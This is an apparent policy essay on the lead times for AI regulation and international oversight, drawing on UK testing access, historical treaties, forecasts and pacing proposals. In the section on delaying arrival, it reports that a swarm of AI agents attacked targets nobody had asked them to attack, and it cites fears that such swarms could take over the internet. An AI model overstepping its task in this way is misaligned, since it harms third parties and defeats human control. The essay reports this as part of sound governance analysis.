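The British institute's access to models depends on developers' agreement. On 1 September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to a limited group of approved partners without first submitting it to the institute. The Financial Times reported the decision, and according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, Anthropic had never before left the institute out of its pre-release tests and gave similar US organisations access.

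Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports that the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged in a letter to a parliamentary committee that it had no access to the model. Anthropic's announcement, quoted by Stan (2026) in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, likewise described the model as "only available to a set of U.S. organizations". Anthropic said it was working with the US government to widen access, but did not publicly explain why it had left the institute out.

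Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until US officials had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. A US official told Politico that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. That may explain the decision on Mythos 5.1, though the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release in the same month.

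The institute regained at least some access in October. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, said its scientists were testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes that he did not name all the others. Narayan conceded that a country relying on someone else's technology could not count on any arrangement to be permanent.

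Parliament had an early warning of this weakness. Developers had agreed at the Bletchley summit in November 2023 to submit new models for testing. Six months later, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence* raised concerns about suggestions that some had not. It asked the next government to name any that refused. In November 2026, another Commons committee called for statutory powers of access. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, the committee also wants a separate regulator that could pause risky training or prohibit a model's release. The institute would supply technical evidence, ministers would decide which risks are acceptable, and the regulator would enforce the limits.

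Such a law would solve only part of the problem. Parliament can make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, which would give companies that want British customers a strong reason to comply. But Anthropic was not offering Mythos 5.1 in Britain, so the condition would not have applied to it. A British law also cannot make the US government release a model that it wants to review first. Countries without leading developers therefore need an agreement with the US government as well as a law, and their estimates of lead time should include the time needed to negotiate that agreement.

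The European AI Office has the legal powers that the British institute lacks, but it is also outside the United States. Winter and Bullock point out that most frontier developers are based there, which limits what European authorities can learn about the most advanced models. In September 2026, Anthropic gave ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, the older Mythos 5 model, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

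For planning purposes, a testing body has two start dates, the date it can run useful tests and the date it can require developers to allow them. Britain reached the first in 13 months but had not reached the second by November 2026, 43 months after it announced the taskforce. A legislature that counts only the first date will overestimate how prepared it is, because a developer is most likely to refuse a test when the results could stop or delay a release.

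### Shortening lead times

Borrowing staff is the quickest way to gain expertise, as the CFPB did from other regulators and the British institute did from companies and intelligence agencies. GAO recommended that OSHA make more use of the experts at a federal research institute on workplace hazards. But borrowed staff may go back to their old jobs, taking their knowledge with them. People from AI companies may also find it hard to judge former colleagues, or may hope to work with them again. A government can reduce these risks with conflict-of-interest rules and competitive pay, although if the rules are strict, fewer people will be willing to come.

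Regulating under an existing statute can save the years it takes to pass a new one, but a rule that depends on a president's order can disappear under the next president, even if its burden is light. Under President Biden, the Commerce Department relied on the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial production for national defence, to propose a rule requiring frontier developers to report safety tests and security measures. Winter and Bullock estimate that it would have obliged about five companies to send one email every few months. Some conservatives objected to the use of that Act, and the government abandoned the rule after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it.

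In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models. Officials lifted the restrictions within weeks, after informal negotiations, as Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) recount in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*. No new agency could have acted so fast. But Ramzanali and Lenhart warn that governments build up "regulatory debt" when they keep stretching laws written for other purposes, because each new patch makes the system harder to run. They also cite the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who consider this kind of presidential action less transparent, accountable and stable than a statute.

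Adopting standards that an industry has already written is faster still. Congress told OSHA to do this in its first two years and excused it from the usual procedures. OSHA based hundreds of requirements on about 200 such standards, but GAO found that the vast majority had not changed since, despite decades of advances in machinery. An AI regulator that copied companies' current safety practices into law would be working within months, but it would need to be required to update them, because they would go out of date much faster than rules on machinery.

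Governments can also license private testers, who may already have the staff and equipment that a new agency lacks. Ramzanali and Lenhart report that an Illinois law will soon require frontier developers to hire independent auditors, and that California will soon designate and oversee organisations that verify AI risks. Testers who depend on developers for their fees may judge them too leniently. A regulator could reduce this risk by assigning testers itself and paying them from a levy on developers.

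Even with private testers, someone in government must be able to judge whether a tester is competent, and someone must have the power to act on a bad result. Advocates of self-regulation for AI often point to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that oversees US securities brokers. Ramzanali and Lenhart reply that FINRA works only because it enforces federal securities law under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency. Licensing private testers can shorten the wait for tests, but a government that has not yet built its own expertise will struggle to tell a good tester from a lenient one.

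## How long international institutions take to build

A national law gives a government little control over a model that a developer trains and keeps in another country, as Britain found with Mythos 5.1. Governments that want rules to apply across borders have to negotiate them, which usually takes longer than passing a law at home. Negotiators must agree on a text, enough countries must ratify it, and someone must set up a way to verify that members comply. In three arms-control cases, the time from the first proposal to working verification ranged from about eight years to more than fifty.

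### Three arms-control bodies

President Dwight Eisenhower proposed an international atomic agency in a speech to the United Nations on 8 December 1953. The statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) took effect in July 1957, less than four years later. The statute allowed the agency to inspect only nuclear projects that it had assisted or that governments had placed under its supervision. The agency's board adopted the first inspection rules, known as safeguards, in 1961. They covered only small reactors, and inspections began in 1962.

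Wider powers took another decade. The Soviet Union opposed safeguards until about 1963. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, required members without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. Diplomats drafted a model agreement for these comprehensive safeguards in about nine months, because the treaty set a deadline and the agency already had years of inspection experience. The first such agreement, with Finland, took effect in February 1972.

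Comprehensive safeguards still had a serious gap, because inspectors mainly checked the material that governments declared. After the Gulf War of 1991, they found that Iraq had been secretly trying to enrich uranium while under safeguards. The IAEA started a reform programme in 1993 and planned to finish it in two years, but it took four. The resulting Additional Protocol of May 1997 gives inspectors more information and access to more places, but only in countries that accept it. The IAEA was by then 40 years old, so an agency can open long before it is able to catch a determined cheat.

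Work on chemical weapons went more slowly at first. Governments banned their use in war in 1925 but appointed no inspectors. Negotiators in Geneva set up a working group on a full ban in 1980. One of the hardest questions was whether a country could demand a sudden inspection of any site in another country. The United States proposed allowing this in 1984, and the Soviet Union accepted the principle in 1987. Negotiators finished the text in 1992, after the Cold War had ended. The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect on 29 April 1997, 180 days after the 65th country ratified it.

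The countries that signed the convention in January 1993 began building its inspectorate before it took effect. A preparatory commission in The Hague hired and trained inspectors, wrote their procedures and bought their equipment. Several governments had already held trial inspections at chemical plants, with the industry's help, during the negotiations. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons was therefore able to begin inspections in June 1997, little more than a month after the convention took effect.

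Technical preparation for the nuclear test ban began long before formal talks on a comprehensive treaty. India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to testing in April 1954. In 1976, negotiators in Geneva set up a group of scientists to work out how seismic stations in many countries could jointly detect underground explosions. The group ran large international trials in 1984, 1991 and 1995. Formal talks began in 1994 and took only two years, partly because the scientists had already done much of the work on monitoring.

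The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has never taken effect, because 44 named countries must all ratify it first. After Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, nine of those ratifications were missing, including those of the United States and China. The signatories have still built most of the planned network of 321 monitoring stations, which pick up shock waves in the ground, sound in the oceans and air, and traces of radioactive material. The unfinished network detected North Korea's first nuclear test in October 2006 and the country's five later tests. But the signatories cannot send inspectors to a suspicious site until the treaty takes effect.

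### The Montreal Protocol

The agreement to protect the ozone layer came faster. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. International negotiations began in 1982 and first produced the Vienna Convention of March 1985, which committed members to share research and included a procedure for adding binding protocols later. It contained no limits on CFCs, so governments that opposed limits could still sign it.

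Two months later, British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, and it took effect in January 1989. It required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s. Negotiators accepted this cut before scientists had established that CFCs were causing the Antarctic loss.

The Montreal Protocol's negotiators could start with a modest target because the protocol let members tighten it easily later. If members fail to reach consensus, they can adjust the limits on chemicals already listed in its annexes by a qualified majority, and the change binds every member without new ratification. In June 1990, members used this procedure to turn the 50 percent cut in CFCs into a complete phase-out. The change took effect in March 1991. At the same meeting, they added new chemicals by formal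 amendment, which countries had to ratify, and that took until August 1992.

| Agreement | Starting point | Took effect | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | Eisenhower's speech, 1953 | 1957 | First inspections, 1962; first comprehensive agreement, 1972 |
| Chemical weapons | Geneva working group, 1980 | 1997 | First inspections, 1997 |
| Nuclear test ban | Nehru's appeal, 1954 | Not in force | Network detected a nuclear test, 2006 |
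| Montreal Protocol | Ozone hypothesis, 1974 | 1989 | National reports and measurements of the air |

The ozone negotiators also had an easier problem. A small number of companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, supported international limits in 1986, when substitutes looked feasible. The protocol restricted trade with countries that stayed out. It gave developing countries ten extra years to comply and, from 1990, money to help them do so. It needed no inspectors because members report their own production and trade, and scientists can measure CFCs in the air. In 2018, scientists used these measurements to show that someone was making a banned CFC again, and they later traced much of it to eastern China.

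Frontier AI also has few producers, and a framework treaty with adjustable limits would suit a technology that changes so quickly. But governments want advanced AI to get ahead of their rivals, which was never why they wanted CFCs, and no substitute would give them the same advantage. Other countries also can't detect an AI training run by measuring the air, as they can with CFC emissions. The Montreal Protocol is therefore a better model for how to write an AI treaty than for how quickly governments would agree to one.

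### The Baruch Plan

In 1946, the United States tried to put nuclear technology under international control while it was still the only country with the bomb. A report by Under Secretary of State Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, a public power official, proposed an international authority that would own or control uranium and all dangerous nuclear work. Bernard Baruch, a financier and President Truman's chosen negotiator, presented a version of this plan to the United Nations on 14 June. He added that no country should be able to veto the punishment of violators. Under his plan, the United States would give up its bombs only after the system of control was working.

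The Soviet Union wanted the order reversed, with the bombs destroyed before controls were set up. In December, ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan could not go ahead without Soviet consent, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

In 1944 the physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to approach the Soviet Union before the bomb was finished, but they refused. An approach then would at least have avoided the quarrel over who should disarm first, since nobody yet had a bomb to give up. Stalin might also have trusted an offer more if it had come before Hiroshima.

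However, Stalin already knew about the American project from his spies and had started a small one of his own. He would have had to let foreigners inspect and run industrial sites inside the Soviet Union, which he was unlikely to accept in any year. Bohr's proposal would also have required leaders to give up a secret weapon in the middle of a war, before anyone had shown that it worked. Earlier timing would have removed one obstacle but left the larger ones, so it probably could not have saved the plan.

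Even if the Soviet Union had accepted the Baruch Plan in June 1946, the proposed international authority would have had only 38 months to take control of mines and plants before the date of the first Soviet test. By comparison, the IAEA first inspected small reactors more than eight years after Eisenhower proposed the agency in his Atoms for Peace speech. Soviet consent might have slowed the Soviet project, but only if inspectors had arrived soon enough to check compliance.

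Writers on AI mostly treat the plan as a warning. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites Boudreaux and colleagues, who argue that rivals will not see a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's technological lead. The review also cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who concludes from the leaks at Los Alamos that a leading AI developer could not keep its key ideas secret for long. If Ord is right, a country that waits until it is safely ahead to propose controls may lose its lead before negotiations end.

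### International work on AI since 2023

Governments have set up international bodies on AI quickly, but none can inspect a developer. At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on the risks of AI. Summits followed in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. Agreement did not grow steadily from one summit to the next. The United States and Britain declined to sign the Paris statement in February 2025.

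Nine countries and the European Union launched a network of AI safety institutes in November 2024, a year after the Bletchley summit. Its members run the same tests on the same models and compare results, so that one country can use another's findings. China is not a member. In December 2025, the members dropped "safety" from the network's name and added "measurement" and "evaluation".

The United Nations moved at a similar pace. Governments agreed in September 2024 to create a scientific panel on AI, and the General Assembly appointed its 40 members in February 2026, with the United States voting against. The panel summarises research and cannot prescribe policy. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) identifies a deeper difficulty in that international organisations are often badly suited to involving companies directly, and often oppose it. The General Assembly's first AI resolution, in March 2024,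 only "encourages the private sector to adhere to applicable international and domestic laws". The chemical industry helped to test inspections during the chemical weapons talks, and an AI inspectorate would need similar help from developers because they hold the models.

The United States and China have begun to discuss AI directly. They met in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden, but did not hold a second round. In September 2026 they resumed talks as part of their trade negotiations, according to a Chinese commerce ministry announcement reported in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Days later, during President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, they agreed to continue the dialogue and create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The announcement did not specify when the channel would start, which incidents it would cover, or what each side would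 disclose, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026).

The White House said the U.S.-China dialogue on AI would meet by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The two governments then chose 27 November, according to 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from Taiwan. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the session as due that month. Whether it took place as planned is unconfirmed.

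Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). No written statement from the talks included the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese foreign ministry was more cautious, referring to keeping AI under human control but not to limits on military systems (Centrum.cz, *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*). Biden and Xi had agreed in November 2024 that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons, according to the same article.

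Leaders can make such pledges quickly because nobody has to build anything first, but verification may never follow. The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975, and talks on adding inspections to it collapsed in 2001. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor the Shenzhen pledge, or which operations count as major.

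China and the United States also disagree about where to negotiate. China wants the United Nations to be the main channel, its foreign ministry said in Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026), though it is willing to keep talking to Washington. Trump opposes what he calls "globalist regulation". Asked in November 2026 about an AI declaration that the United States had reportedly signed with nine other countries, the Chinese foreign ministry objected to closed and exclusive groups, according to 界面's *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理，不应当搞封闭排他小圈子* (2026). The bilateral dialogue is valuable partly because both governments are willing to use it.

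### Building before agreement

As with a national regulator, governments can save time by overlapping the stages of building an international institution, starting some parts before they agree on the rest. If a treaty takes five years to negotiate and four to ratify, and its inspectorate takes four to build, completing these stages one after another takes 13 years. Building the inspectorate during ratification, as signatories did for chemical weapons, cuts the total to nine. Settling the technical methods before talks begin, as the seismologists did, may also shorten the negotiation.

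Measurement methods are the easiest part to build early for AI, because scientists can develop them without anyone accepting a limit. The network of institutes is already developing them through joint tests. Bessent has said he wants the US–China dialogue to cover good practice in testing advanced models, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. Sharing methods carries some risk, since a rival can learn what to look for from a test for dangerous skills. Governments may therefore share a test's procedure but keep its most sensitive questions secret.

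A communication channel also needs no treaty, but it needs preparation at home. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, says each government would first have to require its big AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then agree on a threshold for notifying each other, and would probably need technical staff for the job. A government without a domestic reporting rule may learn of an incident too late to warn anyone. Each country can pass this kind of process rule without waiting for the other.

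Preparation cannot secure the consent of the countries that matter. Inspectors need a legal right to enter a data centre or examine a model, and a limit on training binds only the countries that have agreed to it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty that cites a precedent for each of its articles, cautions that precedent shows a plan is feasible, not that it will work. Nobody has yet shown that inspectors could reliably find a hidden training run, so research on detection has to come before any promise to verify a ban.

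Negotiators can at least avoid letting any single country block a treaty from taking effect. The chemical weapons treaty took effect once any 65 countries had ratified it, while the nuclear test ban still can't take effect until 44 named countries ratify it. The looser condition would help an AI treaty less than it helped the chemical one, because an AI treaty without the United States and China would leave out most of the developers it was meant to cover.

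## From forecasts to start dates

A government can use backward scheduling to find the latest safe date to start work on a rule. It takes the date the capability is forecast to arrive, then subtracts the rule's lead time and a margin for delays. If a capability is forecast to arrive in January 2034, the rule against it takes five years to develop, and the legislature wants a year to spare, work must begin by January 2028.

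The margin covers unplanned delays, such as a lawsuit or a blocked nomination. It should be large for technical rules, because OSHA's standards took from 15 months to 19 years. Sometimes the latest safe start date has already passed. If a rule takes four years to put in place and the capability it addresses is expected in mid-2028, work should have begun by mid-2024, even with no margin. A government in that position can look for a faster measure, accept that the rule may come late, or try to delay the capability.

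### Planning for a range of dates

Forecasters give a range of arrival dates, and a government that plans around the middle of the range may start far too late. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts that a panel of AI experts made in April and May 2026 for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI). The term loosely means AI that can do most of the work people do, but the institute defined it strictly. The system must be on sale, cost no more than five times as much as human labour, and outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks.

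The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that AGI existed. Assuming this happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. Superforecasters, who have strong records of predicting world events, gave a median date of 2047.

Suppose a rule takes five years to put in place and the legislature wants a one-year margin. To be ready for AGI in 2050, it would have to start in 2044. But the panel's figures also imply a roughly 20 percent chance that AGI arrives by 2039 (0.8 × 0.25), and to be ready by then it would have to start in 2033. The choice between these dates depends on how much risk of being late the legislature will accept, which is a political judgement that forecasters can't make for it.

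In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) advise officials to treat forecasts as scenarios to prepare for. They note that defence planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan even if they think one is unlikely. The researchers also want governments to name in advance the observations that would make them reassess, such as AI systems completing several-week software projects on their own.

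### Forecasts of different milestones

The AI Futures Project, a research group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts a narrower milestone, the automated coder. An AI company has an automated coder when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported in April that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for this milestone had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

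Part of the change came from measurements by METR, a nonprofit that estimates the length of software tasks that AI systems can complete. Kokotajlo now thought this length doubled every 4 months, instead of the 5.5 he had previously assumed. Because a new model had impressed him, he also reduced the task length he thought an automated coder would need to handle, from three years of a person's work to one.

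In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) used a different measure, the speedup that AI gives programmers at leading companies. Kokotajlo estimated that programmers were working twice as fast with AI, and that an automated coder would correspond to 20 times as fast. He assumed that the speedup minus one doubles every five months. That quantity must grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, and puts the automated coder at about May 2028. The update also derives a doubling time of 3.5 months from surveys of Anthropic's staff, which would move the date to about November 2027.

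The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* also states that its dates assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible. It does not predict whether governments will slow development. Even on that assumption, Brendan Halstead gave only a 60 percent chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and 80 percent by January 2035.

In November, the group greatly shortened its timelines after four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times as fast), and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, then forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They define this roughly as the point where a company would rather have only AI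 researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

Outsiders cannot check much of the evidence for this change. Anthropic redacted the most important data as commercially sensitive, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Lifland and colleagues published within days and warned that their modelling might contain errors. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of such an acceleration by November below 4 percent. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees that forecasts should move to earlier dates but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent.

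Data on everyday work suggest slower progress. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses figures from OpenAI and Google to estimate the length of the tasks AI can complete inside those companies with 80 percent success. His estimates are about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after his own adjustments, and 9 at Google. In METR's tests, one model had already reached more than three hours in May. Naam attributes this gap to real work being messier than test problems, which is a good reason to doubt dates extrapolated from tests alone.

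But long forecasts have a poor recent record too. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and AI experts had expected too little, while company leaders had expected slightly too much. For example, experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's own survey predicted that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete 3.4-hour tasks with 80 percent success, but METR had already recorded 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

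Metaculus, a website that combines volunteers' forecasts, has separate questions for weaker and stronger forms of AGI. Sarma and colleagues report that forecasts based on criteria like these have shortened from 50 years to five, counted from 2025, even where the criteria require skill in robotics, which the Forecasting Research Institute's definition leaves out. The wording of the questions matters a great deal. In one large survey they cite, AI researchers gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour.

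These dates are for different milestones, so they do not fit on one scale from optimist to pessimist. Someone could consistently expect an automated coder in 2028 and the panel's version of AGI in 2050. Neither milestone is the capability that a legislature fears. An automated coder might bring forward the date when AI can carry out a serious cyberattack unaided, but a government still needs a forecast of that date.

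### A toy calculation

A simple calculation shows how much a forecast can matter to the choice between acting and waiting. Suppose that a capability which has not yet arrived has the same chance of arriving every year, and that its median arrival is m years away. The chance that it has still not arrived then halves every m years. The probability that a rule which starts working L years from now comes too late is

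1 − 2^(−L/m).

Kokotajlo's April median of mid-2028 is about 1.6 years from December 2026, and mid-2050 is about 23.5 years away. A rule that takes four years to start working has about a 0.82 probability of being late with the 2028 date and about 0.11 with the 2050 date.

| Years until the rule works | Chance it is late, median mid-2028 | Chance it is late, median mid-2050 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.03 |
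| 2 | 0.58 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 0.82 | 0.11 |
| 7 | 0.95 | 0.19 |

Under the break-even rule, a legislature should adopt a costly early rule that prevents all the harm if waiting gives it more than a 0.4 chance of being late. For a cheap rule, the threshold is 0.04. If waiting means a rule in four years, a legislature that expects the capability in mid-2028 should adopt the costly rule now, while one that expects it in mid-2050 should wait. Both should adopt the cheap rule now. The costly rule is worth adopting now if the median forecast puts the capability less than about 5.4 years away (spring 2032). For the cheap rule, the cutoff is about 68 years.

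This agreement on the cheap rule is fragile. If the rule prevents only half the harm and has an even chance of blocking a better one, its break-even value is 0.39. The two forecasters then disagree about the cheap rule, and both should reject the costly one, whose break-even value is 0.87.

The calculation mixes medians for two different milestones. It also uses a constant yearly chance, which does not fit what forecasters believe. With a median in mid-2050, a constant chance implies a 25 percent chance by late 2036, but the panel put that point at 2039, so the calculation exaggerates the panel's near-term risk. For short forecasts, it understates the chance of a long wait. A constant chance that matched Halstead's 60 percent by January 2030 would leave only about 10 percent after January 2035, whereas he left 20 percent.

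It also assumes that the early rule works immediately. If the early rule takes two years to work and the later one would take four, acting early helps only if the capability arrives between those dates. The chance of that is 0.24 for a forecaster whose median is mid-2028 and 0.05 for one whose median is mid-2050. Both are below 0.4, so even the forecaster who expects the capability soon should now reject the costly rule, because much of the danger comes before any rule could work. If the early rule takes only one year, the chance for that forecaster rises to 0.47 and the costly rule is worth adopting again. A short forecast is therefore a reason to act early only on measures that a government can put in place quickly.

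### Delaying arrival

Governments and companies can also try to delay a capability's arrival. Pushing every possible arrival date a year later lowers a rule's chance of being late by as much as cutting a year from its lead time. If the median arrival date is mid-2028, a two-year delay lowers that chance from 0.82 to 0.58 for a rule with a four-year lead time.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed such a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September 2026. His two reasons were that AI had begun to speed up AI research and that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. If a slowdown gave researchers "even an extra year or two", he argued, they could use it to make AI systems safer. He thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little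 sense, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about these dangers from them.

Amodei's plan asks companies to let outside evaluators work inside them, companies in democratic countries to coordinate on limits, and governments to seek a wider agreement. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, adds principles for legislation. Amodei still rejects a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he fears authoritarian states would build advanced AI first.

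The November essay proposes a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve the next one. A qualified agency could extend the wait. Gupta reports in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI 'speed limits', delays next frontier model* that Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. Anthropic adopted a voluntary 14-day version. It also postponed the first stage of training its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's security and alignment (how reliably it does what its developers intend).

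These periods are much shorter than the time it takes to build institutions. In the toy calculation, a single 90-day delay lowers the chance that a rule that takes four years is late from 0.82 to 0.80, and a 14-day delay makes almost no difference. The hoped-for year or two would be more useful. Two years would cover the 13 months that Britain took to publish its first test results, or the CFPB's wait for a first enforcement action, but not the four or five years that a technical safety rule may need.

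A waiting period applies to each new generation of models, so the delays can add up. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) assumes six more generations before humans lose control, so Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait would total 84 days. He calls the offer hopelessly inadequate and compares Amodei to someone driving through thick fog near a cliff who slows down slightly when he ought to stop. He also objects that Amodei will not adopt the longer wait unless competitors do, since in his view a company on course to destroy the world should stop whatever its rivals do.

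Häggström's calculation is more favorable to the proposed law. Six waits of 60 to 90 days add up to about 12 to 18 months, close to the lower end of what Amodei hopes for. But the real delay would probably be shorter, because staff could keep working on the next model with older AI systems during each wait, then use the new model to catch up once the wait ended.

Industry critics consider even this too much. *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Freedom Bunker's hostile account of the plan, quotes Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil. He argues that Amodei says nothing about how to control the officials empowered to stop AI, and that the rules would let established companies shut out newcomers. Another critic accused Anthropic of missing its training schedule and presenting the delay as restraint. Anthropic disclosed a postponement of more than a month in October, in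 documents for its stock market listing, and explained it as protection against theft of the model. That explanation predates the essay, but outsiders can't tell whether the schedule would have slipped anyway.

Delay is also expensive for developers. Dean Ball, a policy analyst quoted by Willison (2026), points out that companies recover much of a model's training cost in the few months before competitors catch up. Amodei writes that leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Two full 90-day waits could use up a six-month lead if Chinese developers kept their pace. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that Chinese developers would slow down too, because they learn from American models and would have less capable ones to copy or steal from. This is plausible for companies that mostly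 follow American ones, but less so for any that can advance on their own.

A legal waiting period would take time to establish. Congress would have to pass it, and the next Congress does not convene until January 2027. Someone would then have to decide which models count as significantly more capable and check how companies use them internally. The agency with power to extend the wait would also need staff who could judge when to do so. If a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, the law might come too late to slow its development. Companies can start voluntary delays immediately, but they can also end them at any time.

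## Whether waiting for evidence leaves time to act

A legislature that waits for proof of danger assumes the proof will arrive early enough to act on. Dean Ball, the policy analyst quoted earlier, defended that assumption in 2024, when California was debating SB 1047. In *The Timing of AI Regulation*, an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he listed what his opponents would have to believe. Events in 2026 have tested much of that list.

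### Ball's three conditions

Ball thought SB 1047 was premature. He thought the models available at the time were harmless, and the bill would not have applied to any of them. He expected that if later models proved dangerous, the evidence would make a more precise law possible and push the federal government to act. He thought the federal government was better placed than California to regulate frontier models, and he did not want to set a precedent for regulating new technologies based on speculation.

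He argued that waiting would be a mistake only if models leapt from causing little harm to causing catastrophic harm, those models were uncontrolled, and policymakers stayed indifferent while this happened, probably over 6 to 18 months. SB 1047 put catastrophic harm at roughly $500 million in damage.

Ball found the leap the easiest part to believe. The damage from a cyberattack depends more on the target's value than on the attacker's skill, so a model that becomes just good enough to help attackers could do a lot of damage quickly.

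He described four ways in which control could fail:

- A developer releases a dangerous frontier model for anyone to copy. Ball thought few organisations with the billions of dollars needed would be so reckless.
- A developer that keeps its model private controls it badly. He thought this unlikely because such companies can watch how customers use their models and cut off abuse.
- Open developers such as Meta match a dangerous private model and release theirs anyway. He expected their investors and public scrutiny to restrain them.
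- A hostile group or state builds its own model. A US law, let alone a Californian one, would do little about that.

He did not believe the federal government would be indifferent, because it had taken control of much of daily life within weeks during the pandemic. He also thought it could use the Defense Production Act to seize a laboratory's computers.

### Whether delay needs all three

The danger looks small if it requires three conditions at once, because their chances multiply. Suppose the chance of a leap is 0.5, the chance of each of the four control failures is 0.1 and the chance of indifference is 0.2, all independent. The chance of at least one control failure is then 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 0.34, and the chance of all three conditions is 0.5 × 0.34 × 0.2, or about 0.03. That is below even the break-even value of 0.04 for a cheap and fully effective early rule, so the legislature should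 wait.

The third condition is the weak point, because a government can be alarmed and still act too late. The CFPB took three and a half years to turn a statute into a working mortgage rule. At that pace, a government that started on the first day of an 18-month warning would finish two years too late. The condition should therefore be that no working rule exists in time, whatever the reason. If the chance of that is 0.8, the product rises to 0.14, which is enough to justify the cheap rule but still below the costly rule's break-even value of 0.4.

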